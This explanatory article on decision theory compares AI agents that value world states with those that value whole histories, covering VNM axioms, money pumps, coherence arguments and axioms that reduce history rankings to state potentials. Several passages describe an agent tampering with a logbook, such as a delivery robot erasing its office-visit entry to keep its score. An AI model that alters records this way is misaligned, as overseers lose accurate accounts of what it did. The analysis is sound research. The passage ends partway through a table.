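# Preferences over whole histories and preferences over world states: what each does to an agent

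## What is the difference between valuing states and valuing histories?

Decision theory studies how an agent ranks its options and chooses among them. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. It ranks options by the outcomes they may lead to, and those outcomes can be described in two ways. A *state* is a full description of the world, or of a model of it, at one moment. A *history*, or *trajectory*, is a sequence of states over time, sometimes with a record of what the agent did. An agent that ranks states cares how things turn out, while one that ranks histories may also care how they came about.

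*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) illustrates the difference with sports. Only the final result counts in chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, while the manner of the performance also counts in gymnastics, figure skating and diving. Many ordinary goals also concern a whole course of events. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to settle whether the author succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have vanished or been forged. Ngo credits another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, with the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. This musician would not be satisfied with playing the last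 note while falsely believing that the rest came before it.

### A delivery robot and its four histories

Suppose a robot leaves a depot with a parcel. It can reach the lobby through a public corridor or through a private office, which it may not enter. In the lobby it hands the parcel to the recipient or leaves it on the floor, and the run ends. The model has six states: the depot, the corridor, the office, the lobby and the two endings. Four histories are possible:

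1. depot, corridor, lobby, parcel handed over
2. depot, corridor, lobby, parcel on the floor
3. depot, office, lobby, parcel handed over
4. depot, office, lobby, parcel on the floor

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, for example "steer for the corridor, then hand over the parcel". A policy need not fix the history, because the world also affects what happens. Suppose the robot steers badly and, when it heads for the corridor, ends up in the office one time in twenty. The policy then leads to history 1 with probability 0.95 and to history 3 with probability 0.05. A set of possible outcomes with a probability for each is called a *lottery*, so an agent choosing between policies is choosing between lotteries.

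Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually describes such problems as *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the five parts of an MDP as the states, the actions, the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Once the robot is in the lobby, the route it took doesn't affect what can happen next, though it may still affect what the robot prefers.

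The *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step, and in an MDP the agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward three steps away is multiplied by γ³. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the smaller the discount factor, the more the agent focuses on immediate rewards.

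### Four objectives of widening scope

The narrowest objective depends only on the final state. Suppose a handover is worth 10 and a parcel on the floor is worth 4. Histories 1 and 3 then both score 10, histories 2 and 4 both score 4, and going through the office does not lower the score. A robot with this objective takes whichever route is more likely to end in a handover and has no preference between the corridor and the office when the odds are equal.

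A sum over states assigns a value to every state in a history and adds the values up. If the endings keep their values of 10 and 4, the office is worth −3 and every other state is worth 0, the four histories total 10, 4, 7 and 1, so this objective distinguishes the corridor from the office. But a better ending can outweigh the penalty for trespassing. Because 7 is greater than 4, the robot prefers cutting through the office and handing over the parcel to keeping to the corridor and leaving it on the floor. Discounting can reverse that preference. With a discount factor of 1/2, the office, one step in, contributes −1.5, and the two endings, three steps in, contribute 1.25 and 0.5. History 3 then totals −0.25, and history 2 totals 0.5.

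A sum over states, however, cannot make the value of an ending depend on the route. Without discounting, a handover totals 6 more than the floor after both the corridor (10 against 4) and the office (7 against 1). Other state values would change the gap, but it would still be the same on both routes.

An objective over the history of observations does not have this limit, because it assigns a value to the whole sequence of things the robot senses. Suppose every room has a radio beacon, so the robot always knows the state, and a house rule requires a guard to inspect any parcel that has been in the private office. After a trip through the office, leaving the parcel on the lobby floor for the guard is then better than handing it over. Values of 10, 4, 0 and 2 express this preference.

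| History | Final state | Sum over states | History of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corridor, handed over | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Corridor, on the floor | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3. Office, handed over | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 4. Office, on the floor | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A robot that follows the last column needs a memory. In the lobby, it should hand over the parcel if it came by the corridor and put it down if it came through the office, even though the current state is the same either way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a process with the same structure, in which two routes meet and then fork again, to illustrate that when preferences over trajectories are unrestricted, the best decision may depend on the agent's entire past.

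Without the beacons, the comparison depends on what the robot's sensors can detect. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats such cases as partially observable MDPs, in which the agent must infer the hidden state from its history of observations. If the corridor and the office look alike to the robot's camera, both routes produce the same observations, and the objective over observations values them equally. A sum over the true states would still penalize the route through the office. The objective over observations is therefore broader than the objective over states only where the robot observes the full state.

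The widest objective covers both observations and actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a history this way, as an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on. With the bad steering, a robot that headed for the corridor but strayed into the office passes through the same rooms and senses the same things as one that drove in on purpose. Only the steering commands differ, so an objective must include actions to rank the accident above the trespass. If the beacons are missing, the two routes can be told apart only by the steering commands, and a robot that strayed into the office without noticing has the same history as one that reached the corridor.

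MDPs don't fit this order exactly, because their rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. A sum of rewards can therefore penalize the robot for steering at the office. But the penalty is the same whatever happened before, so a sum of rewards still can't express the house rule about inspection.

The distinction assumes that the final state holds no trace of the route. If the office door keeps a log, delivering through the office leaves a record that delivering through the corridor does not, and a robot that values only the final state can prefer the state without that record. Ngo adds that, strictly speaking, nobody ever returns to the same state, since the agent is at least older and has new memories. A reader of *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, an essay by Steve Byrnes about AIs that accept shutdown, imagined a logbook that records every event as it happens. Preferences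 about the past could then be expressed as preferences about the book's contents in the far future. Byrnes replied that the result depends on how secure the book is. An agent that can tamper with the book will do so, as is typical of an agent that values only the end result. If nobody can tamper with it, the agent in effect values histories, and the book is just the way its designers achieved that.

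The same method works in a model. If we add a marker to the robot's state that switches on when the robot enters the office, the objective in the last column of the table becomes an objective over final states. So whether an objective concerns states or histories always depends on how the states are described.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The scores in the table carry more information than an order, because they also settle which risks the robot will take. The classic account of where such numbers come from is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries and puts four conditions on them, the *VNM axioms*:

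- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For any probability p above 0, A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C.

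According to the theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some *utility function* u, which gives every outcome a number. This expected utility is the sum of p(x)u(x) over the possible outcomes x.

The proof constructs the utilities from the agent's preferences between gambles. For the robot with the undiscounted sum over states, history 1 is best and history 4 worst, and we can fix their utilities at 10 and 1. We then find the gamble between these two that the robot considers exactly as good as history 3. If that gamble gives a 2/3 chance of history 1 and a 1/3 chance of history 4, history 3 must have a utility of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7. We could have chosen any other zero point and unit, so the utility function is unique only up to those two choices. For the same reason, a reward of "7" has no meaning by itself,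 as Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Its meaning comes from the preferences that the numbers jointly represent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reviews well-known objections to all four axioms. Completeness requires an agent to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity is disputed when a different feature stands out in each comparison, such as speed between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why preferences should be transitive in such a case, while the philosopher John Broome holds that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared to. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people deny this, though they would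 presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence conflicts with choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people then prefer the chance of $2,500. Independence forbids this switch because both options lost the same thing. These disputes are about risk and comparison, and they arise whether the outcomes are states or histories.

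### What can count as an outcome

The axioms don't restrict what counts as an outcome. The theorem yields a utility function over final states if the outcomes are the robot's two endings, and one over histories if the outcomes are the four histories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that preferences between lotteries over finitely many trajectories, or histories, can be represented by a utility function over those trajectories if and only if the preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.

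Valuing histories allows far more possible preferences than valuing states. Once the zero point and unit of utility are set, valuing two endings only requires deciding which is better, while valuing four histories requires choosing two more numbers. Ten such forks in a row would produce 1,024 histories, each with its own utility, whereas a sum over states needs values only for twenty rooms and the places that join them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that under the VNM axioms alone, each trajectory is an entirely independent item, and the utility function reflects none of the structure of the process.

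Ngo concludes that no coherence theorem (a result that derives utility maximization from consistency requirements) requires an agent to value states instead of histories. Anyone who expects a capable agent to value states therefore needs a further premise. Without it, coherence rules out no behavior, because any behavior fits some ranking of histories. Additional axioms can restrict the ranking so that it depends only on a sum of values over states, or only on the final state.

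Requiring an objective to be a sum does not restrict it by itself. Bowling and colleagues show that any utility function over histories can be written as a sum of rewards, where the reward for each step is the change in utility it brings. Under the inspection rule, if every run that has only reached the lobby has a utility of 0, handing over the parcel earns 10 after the corridor and 0 after the office. These rewards add up to the correct totals, but computing them requires a complete memory of the past. A sum over states is narrower because each term depends on one state alone.

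Writers use "state-based" in two senses. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, describes the agent in an MDP as maximizing "a discounted sum of state-based rewards", and contrasts this with a utility function over final outcomes. When Byrnes writes of preferences over future states, he means states of the world after a course of action is over, and preferably long after. A penalty for each visit to the office is state-based in the MDP sense but not in Byrnes's, because the visits happen along the way. From here on, "state-based" covers both a *final-state objective*, which depends only on the last state, and a *sum over states*, which adds up values given to single states, with or without a discount. A *history-based objective* ranks whole histories and need not reduce to values of single states.

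## Do coherence arguments constrain an agent that values histories?

A *coherence argument* is an attempt to defend the VNM axioms by showing that an agent whose preferences violate one will sometimes end up worse off by its own standards. The usual demonstration is a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a loss.

### The pizza trader

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, describes a simple money pump in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. These preferences run in a circle, so they violate transitivity. The customer is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza when the offers begin:

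1. For one cent, the customer can have pineapple instead of mushroom. The customer prefers pineapple and pays.
2. Before the slice arrives, the customer can switch from pineapple to onion for free, and accepts.
3. The customer can then switch from onion to mushroom, again for free, and accepts.

The customer now has the original slice and one cent less. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, because refusing every offer does strictly better. Any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings would have prevented the loss, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

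The verdict depends on describing each outcome by the slice and the money alone. If we describe whole histories instead, the customer could have kept the mushroom slice (K), paid and stopped at pineapple (P), paid and stopped at onion (O), or paid and gone all the way round to mushroom (M). The three trades show that the customer prefers P to K, O to P and M to O. These preferences fit the ranking M, O, P, K, which is not circular. They become circular only if we add that K is better than M because both end with the same slice and K leaves an extra cent. A customer who values histories may disagree. Steve Byrnes, in the essay on corrigibility, imagines one who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, and to whom that entertainment is worth more than a cent.

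Yudkowsky's example of a fruit trader makes the same assumption. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, which is a loss at any exchange rate if she values apples and cares only about the fruit she has. Yudkowsky grants that logic can't prove all apples equally good, since a person may prefer particular apples. A person could also consistently prefer apples with a particular past.

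### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every policy maximizes some utility function over histories, including the policy of the pizza customer. For any policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it gets less.

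The construction needs a small repair when runs can differ in length. Suppose a policy switches the agent off at the third step, for a total utility of 3. An agent that skipped the switch-off would lose one point but could collect many more by following the policy for another hundred steps. Setting the utility to 0 for the rest of the run after the first departure from the policy prevents this. Departing at step three then yields a total of 2, so following the policy is again the best choice.

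Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that looks up its actions in a randomly generated table. None of them has a goal in the ordinary sense, yet each maximizes a utility function of this kind, and no particular series of trades exploits them. Shah explains that the VNM theorem allows such agents because most of its axioms concern lotteries, so little remains except transitivity in a world without chance. An observer can always put the history an agent chooses at the top of a transitive ranking.

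Shah disputes an argument that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue goals, which may make it dangerous. According to the argument, such an AI will be coherent, a coherent agent maximizes expected utility, and an agent that maximizes expected utility pursues goals. Shah accepts that a very capable agent will look to us like a maximizer of expected utility, but replies that this description fits every possible agent, so we can't infer from it that an agent has goals. People may still build AIs that pursue goals, and Shah thinks that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function usually would, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. But coherence theorems don't imply either of these claims, which are about how people build AIs.

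Coherence constrains an agent more when it values only final states. Suppose the delivery robot can hand over the parcel or put it on the floor directly from either the corridor or the office. A policy specifies one action for each room, so there are four policies. If the robot values only the final state and prefers one of the two final states, it will choose that one in both rooms. This rules out the two mixed policies, such as handing over the parcel from the corridor but putting it on the floor from the office. If the robot values histories, any of the four policies can be optimal.

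*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a general version by working backward from the values of the final states. A policy is optimal for those values exactly when each step keeps the highest reachable final value within reach. If a policy chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same time step, it can be optimal only if the highest final value reachable from A and from B is the same.

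The test requires knowledge of the whole policy, including what the robot would do in rooms it never enters. Someone who watches a single run sees the robot choose in only one room, so they can't find an inconsistency. An indifferent agent also passes the test. As Richard Ngo notes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, an agent that values all outcomes equally is coherent whatever it does, even if the outcomes are states. To exclude this case, we need a further assumption about how often a realistic agent is indifferent.

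### When are two outcomes different?

Philosophers discussed this problem before anyone raised it about AI. In an example from John Broome, a man called Maurice has preferences that seem circular. He prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly.

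A defender of Maurice can split "staying home" into two outcomes, one where he has turned down Rome and one where he has turned down the mountains. Maurice then ranks refusing Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third and the cowardly refusal of mountaineering last, so his preferences no longer form a circle. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, examines this way of rescuing transitivity and other requirements from counterexamples, which philosophers call *reindividuation*. Filipović also relays Broome's warning that it can make the requirements vacuous. If we may split outcomes whenever we like, we can remove any circle, just as the change from slices to histories removed the pizza customer's.

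The new ranking is also hard to test. It implies that Maurice prefers staying home after turning down Rome over staying home after turning down the mountains. Nobody can offer him that choice, because each outcome includes the alternative he turned down.

Broome's answer is that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies a preference between them. If refusing the mountains is cowardly, and cowardice is a reason to rank one stay at home below another, Maurice's preferences are consistent. If not, he should be indifferent between the two stays, and his preferences are circular.

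The same rule leads to different conclusions about different pizza traders. For a customer who cares only about taste, the mushroom slice after three swaps is no different from the one on offer at the start, so the swaps don't justify a preference. There is then only one mushroom outcome, apart from the missing cent, and the money pump succeeds. A customer who enjoys sending the waiter on errands gets a pleasure from the swaps that the original slice didn't provide. If that pleasure, though unkind, is a reason to prefer the longer history, the two outcomes differ and the customer's preferences are not circular. Both customers make the same trades, so deciding whether their preferences are circular requires a judgment about what counts as a reason, which the axioms do not supply.

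Broome's rule also doesn't turn every history-based objective into a state-based one. The inspection rule from the delivery example plausibly justifies valuing a handover differently after a trip through the office. For the twitching robot, if nothing justifies a preference between one series of twitches and another, Broome's rule counts them all as one outcome, and the robot may perform any of them. We can fault it only if the twitching uses up something it has reason to keep, such as battery power.

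In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), Broome describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean adds that some *patterns* of preference are irrational. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If outcomes can be split without limit, the moderate Humean can't condemn any pattern. Setting a limit means saying that a preference between two outcomes is sometimes unjustified even on its own, which no Humean accepts.

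*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate view. It argues that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant. On this view, we can judge Maurice's preferences once we have settled which features matter in his decision, without asking whether they *should* matter. This works if we know the agent's concerns, but doesn't help if we have only its behavior and must choose a description to fit it.

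### Actual preferences and fitted preferences

Before the first trade, we can ask a human customer whether going round the toppings and back to mushroom is worth a cent. A customer who says no and then makes all three trades has a problem that an observer can't remove by redescribing the behavior. Katja Grace (2021) replies to Shah on these grounds in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. In Grace's view, an agent is coherent when its behavior fits its actual preferences and beliefs, not merely when some utility function fits its behavior.

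Grace imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Shah's construction provides a utility function that makes each twitch optimal. But suppose Alex twitches because its own preferences conflict. If Alex can notice and correct the conflict, it will do so and start to behave differently.

In a second example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to one with morning classes for $7. It next accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6, which is $1 more than the first membership, and has no access to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and save money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. Its preference for saving money then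 gives it a reason to change.

Grace also compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are enjoying a rest. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stand still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their dispute. So behavior at one time doesn't reveal everything that affects later behavior.

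Grace names three ways in which incoherence can lead to change: the agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may correct it, or coherent competitors may outperform it. Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to come to value the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. It would then waste less and pursue its aims more forcefully. But an agent that really values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent and has no such reason to change. The same holds for an agent that really values a certain kind of history, so Grace's argument applies only to agents whose preferences conflict.

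Grace didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the choices that Allais described. Shah largely agreed with Grace that coherence may turn an agent's weak goals into strong ones, but doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all.

Ngo raised a more basic objection. Grace needs a notion of preference that doesn't reduce to behavior, but tentatively suggests in a footnote that a preference is whatever tends to produce actions favoring some outcomes over others in many circumstances. Ngo replied that this again defines preferences by behavior, so Shah's construction still applies. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and people do die from too much damage, but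 it wouldn't follow that real people have them. A commenter answered that a proof that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points would greatly help them decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but not with building an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. Ngo similarly thinks utilities may be useful in economics and still be a poor guide to how an AI works inside.

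Grace's argument therefore requires evidence of preferences that is separate from the behavior being explained, which is easy to get for people but hard to get for machines. We can ask the couple in the car what they want, and their answers are evidence beyond the fact that the car is standing still. For an AI, we would need similar evidence from its internal workings, and a theory of which parts of them count as preferences. Ngo's essay proposes that we stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and speak instead of "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. In a later note, Ngo doubts that the essay's two definitions, one for preferences over states and one for preferences over trajectories, are useful, but stands by its broad thrust.

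Yudkowsky has since defended the pizza argument on the grounds that reinforcement learning usually scores agents on later outcomes, and so penalizes circular strategies. Such training would eliminate an agent with an overriding preference for circular trades, even though the axioms permit that preference. Byrnes accepted that training could have this effect, but pointed out that this defense adds the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, which the coherence argument had left out.

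To show how much depends on this premise, Byrnes imagined a classroom stock market in which the students don't care about their play money and only want the prices to display funny numbers. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. A critic answered that these students would soon run out of money and leave the trading to others. Byrnes and the critic can both be right. Competition may drive the students out of the market, but their losses don't show that they are incoherent, because they got the funny numbers they wanted.

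### Records that turn histories into states

So far, replacing states with histories has weakened coherence arguments. A logbook that a commenter described to Byrnes lets us turn preferences over histories back into preferences over states. If the logbook is complete and accurate, each final state s can arise from only one history, h(s). A utility function u over histories then gives us one over final states, v(s) = u(h(s)), which ranks each final state as u ranks its history. The commenter added that the real world is full of records, and that nobody could alter all of them consistently and in secret.

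Byrnes grants the formal point and strengthens it. Because the laws of physics are reversible in time, an exact description of the universe at midnight on January 1, 2050 would in principle determine everything that had happened before. But Byrnes considers this a technicality. A preference for telling the truth right now would have to be restated as an extremely complicated preference about the positions of atoms in 2050. Nobody could realistically write down such a preference, and an agent that had it would not behave like one that steers toward a chosen future.

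In practice, as Byrnes pointed out, the result depends on whether the agent can alter the book. Suppose the office door keeps a log, and the delivery robot scores 10 for a handover if the log shows no visit and 0 if it shows one. If the robot can erase the entry, it can drive through the office, clean the log and still score 10. A trip that avoids the office and a trip through it that is later erased from the log end in the same state, so v must give them the same value, and the robot will use the office whenever that makes a handover more likely. If nobody can alter the log, the robot has to stay out of the office to score 10, as it would if it valued the route itself.

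A log that nobody can alter also stops coherence arguments from constraining preferences over final states. The pizza customer never returns to the starting point, because the final state contains a record of three swaps. The toy theorem no longer applies either, because it compares choices made from two different states that can lead to the same next state. If every state includes a full record of the past, two different pasts never lead to the same state. Coherence constrains an agent that values states only if we leave some records out of the description of a state. Deciding which ones to leave out requires the kind of judgment that Broome's rule calls for.

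### Incomplete preferences and a rule with a memory

Some money pumps target circular preferences, and others target violations of completeness, which requires the agent to compare every pair of options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the case for completeness in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley defines a coherence theorem as one showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility, and argues that the theorems people usually cite don't show this. The VNM theorem, for example, connects four axioms to a utility function but isn't about dominated strategies. Anyone who wants to justify the axioms by showing that violating them leads to dominated strategies needs a separate argument for completeness.

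Consider the manager of a charity who has to choose between programs:

- A teaches 100 people to read.
- A− teaches 99 people to read.
- B provides medical care that lets ten people reach the age of sixty.

The manager prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B, or between A− and B. This is a gap in the manager's preferences rather than indifference, because it remains when A is made slightly worse. If the manager valued A and B equally, they would have to prefer B to A−, just as they prefer A to A−.

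The pump starts with the manager in charge of A. Someone offers to exchange A for B, and the manager doesn't prefer A to B, so may accept. Someone then offers to exchange B for A−, and again the manager may accept. The manager then has A−, which is worse than A. This pump is weaker than the one with the pizzas, because the pizza customer preferred each new slice to the last, while the manager's preferences only permit each exchange.

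Thornley proposes blocking it with a rule against choosing any option worse than one already turned down. The manager turned down A by accepting B. Since A− is worse than A, the rule forbids trading B for A−. This never requires the manager to act against a preference, because the manager didn't prefer A− to B. The same rule would also stop the pizza customer after the first trade. The customer turned down mushroom by paying for pineapple, and prefers mushroom to onion, so the rule forbids the switch to onion. But here the rule does require acting against a preference, because the customer also prefers onion to pineapple.

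The rule works only if the agent remembers what it has turned down. A colleague who was in charge of B from the start may accept an offer of A−, because the colleague never turned down A. The manager, who also holds B now, must refuse the same offer. A manager who forgot about A between the two offers would again be vulnerable to the pump.

Suppose an agent always trades A for B and then refuses A−, but always accepts A− when it starts with B. No complete ranking of the three programs could produce both choices. Trading A for B requires B to be at least as good as A, and A is better than A−, so B must be better than A−. But accepting A− in exchange for B requires A− to be at least as good as B. The agent still never ends up with a program worse than one it turned down. Its choices depend on its past, even though its preferences concern only the programs it ends up with. If designers forbid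 an agent to take its past into account, they remove this defense and have to find another way to protect an agent with incomplete preferences.

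## Which axioms turn a ranking of histories into a ranking of states?

Coherence alone lets an agent rank histories in any transitive order, so a ranking of states requires further conditions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add three to the VNM axioms, each stronger than the one before. The outcomes they consider are all the finite histories in an MDP without rewards, including short ones that start in the lobby and an empty one. The added conditions constrain how the utilities of these histories relate to one another, until a history's utility depends only on its first and last states.

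We use the delivery robot as an example throughout, and treat its whole trip from the depot to the lobby as one step to keep the arithmetic short. Under the inspection rule, a parcel that has been through the office should stay on the floor. We can express this rule with utilities of 3 for corridor and handover, 2 for corridor and floor, 0 for office and handover, and 1 for office and floor. We list the robot's utilities in this order from here on.

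### Memorylessness

Memorylessness is the requirement that the past not change how the agent ranks possible futures from the same state. Let τ be any history that ends in state s, let L and M be lotteries over histories that start from s, and write τ·L for "τ followed by L". The axiom is then:

τ·L is at least as good as τ·M exactly when L is at least as good as M.

The values 3, 2, 0 and 1 violate the axiom. With them, a handover is better than the floor after the corridor but worse after the office, and a robot that starts in the lobby can rank the two endings in only one way. The values 3, 2, 0 and −0.5 satisfy the axiom, because a handover is then better than the floor after either route.

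According to the theorem, preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if every step t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where the empty history has a utility of 0. To see why, take a step t that ends in state s. The VNM theorem gives utilities to the lotteries that start from s, and also to the same lotteries with t placed in front. By memorylessness, both sets of utilities represent the same ranking. Two utility functions for one ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit, so the second set must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the first. The constant is r(t) and the multiple is m(t). In the other direction, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number never changes an order, so all utilities of this form are memoryless.

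Suppose a handover from the lobby is worth 1 and the floor is worth 0. The values 3, 2, 0 and −0.5 then give the corridor a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1, and the office a reward of −0.5 and a multiplier of 1/2.

Once the robot is in the lobby, it can ignore how it got there. The past adds a fixed amount to the total utility and multiplies the future's utility by a positive factor, and neither affects which future is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that some optimal policy then depends only on the current state, provided that utilities converge over endless runs. The designer also has less to specify, with two numbers for each step instead of one for each history.

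### Additivity

A memoryless robot may still need to know its past when it compares possible runs. Suppose the robot chooses an ending, and then a fair coin toss decides which of two runs takes place. On heads, the robot is in the lobby and carries out the ending it chose. On tails, a different run takes place, worth 0 if the robot chose the handover and 0.75 if it chose the floor. If the robot came by the corridor, the heads run is worth 3 with the handover and 2 with the floor, so it chooses the handover, for an expected 1.5 against 1.375. If it came through the office, those values are 0 and −0.5, so it chooses the floor, for an expected 0.125 against 0.

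Additivity forbids this switch. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be histories that end in the same state s, let L and M be lotteries that start from s, let N and K be any lotteries, and let p be any probability. The axiom is:

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K exactly when p(τ₂·L) + (1−p)N is at least as good as p(τ₂·M) + (1−p)K.

In the example, τ₁ and τ₂ are the two routes, L and M are the two endings, and N and K are the runs that follow tails. The values 3, 2, 1 and 0 satisfy the axiom. A handover adds 1 to the value after either route, so the robot chooses it in both cases.

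The theorem states that preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and additivity if and only if u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ), which makes the utility of a history a plain sum of rewards. Additivity implies memorylessness, so r and m already exist, and the proof only has to show that m(t) = 1. Let τ be a continuation of step t with a utility other than 0, and let ε be the empty history. The lotteries ½τ + ½ε and ½ε + ½τ are the same, so the agent is indifferent between them. Additivity lets us put t in front of the first item in each without disturbing the indifference:

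½(t·τ) + ½ε is exactly as good as ½t + ½τ.

In terms of utility, this means ½(r(t) + m(t)u(τ)) = ½r(t) + ½u(τ), so m(t) must be 1. If every continuation is worth 0, the multiplier has no effect and we can set it to 1.

Additivity guarantees that a better first half followed by a better second half makes a better whole, but memorylessness does not. Suppose a handover is worth −1 and the floor −2. The corridor adds 2 and multiplies the value of what follows by 5, while the office adds nothing and halves the value of what follows. The corridor followed by the handover then totals −3, which is worse than the −1 for the office followed by the floor, even though the corridor is the better route and the handover is the better ending.

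Multipliers also arise from risk aversion. An agent whose utility for a total income of x is 1 − 2⁻ˣ gains less from each further unit. Since 1 − 2⁻⁽¹⁺ˣ⁾ = ½ + ½(1 − 2⁻ˣ), earning one unit is a step with a reward of 1/2 and a multiplier of 1/2. This risk-averse agent is memoryless, but its utility isn't a sum of rewards. With most other risk-averse utility functions, an agent isn't memoryless, because its willingness to gamble depends on how much it has already earned.

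As in any MDP, these rewards may depend on the action, so they form a sum over states only if each step's reward depends solely on the resulting state.

### Path-obliviousness

Path-obliviousness is stronger still. Under additivity, we can replace one past with another while keeping the same continuations. Under path-obliviousness, we can replace L and M with any lotteries L′ and M′ that start from another shared state, as long as L′ gives the same probabilities of final states as L, and M′ the same as M. The ranking must stay the same after this replacement, even when L and M are parts of larger lotteries, as in the coin toss.

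It follows that two histories with the same start and the same end are equally good. Let L be the first history and M the second, and let L′ be the second and M′ the first. By the axiom, the first history is at least as good as the second exactly when the second is at least as good as the first. Since the agent can compare them, it must be indifferent.

If every state can be reached from some starting state s₀, the VNM axioms and path-obliviousness hold if and only if there is a function φ on states, called a *potential*, such that

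u(τ) = φ(end) − φ(start).

The proof builds φ from the sum of rewards that additivity already provides. φ(s₀) can have any value, and φ(s) is that value plus the utility of any history from s₀ to s, since all such histories are equally good. Extending one of them from s to s′ adds the utility of the extension, which is therefore φ(s′) − φ(s). In the delivery example, the values 3, 2, 3 and 2 fit potentials of 0 for the depot, 2 for the lobby, 3 for the handover and 2 for the floor. All the robot's options start at the depot, so it has a final-state objective.

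When rewards equal differences in potential between states, a history that returns to its starting point has a utility of 0. Abel and Ho illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds a reward for each day's improvement on the day before. Unless the penalty for slipping back is as large as the reward for improving, the best policy is to improve, slip back and improve again. Differences in potential avoid this problem, and Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that designers can add such rewards to a task without changing which behavior is optimal.

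| Axioms | Form of the utility | Example | What the robot can forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNM only | One free number per history | 3, 2, 0, 1 | Nothing |
| VNM and memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | 3, 2, 0, −0.5 | Its past, when choosing what to do next |
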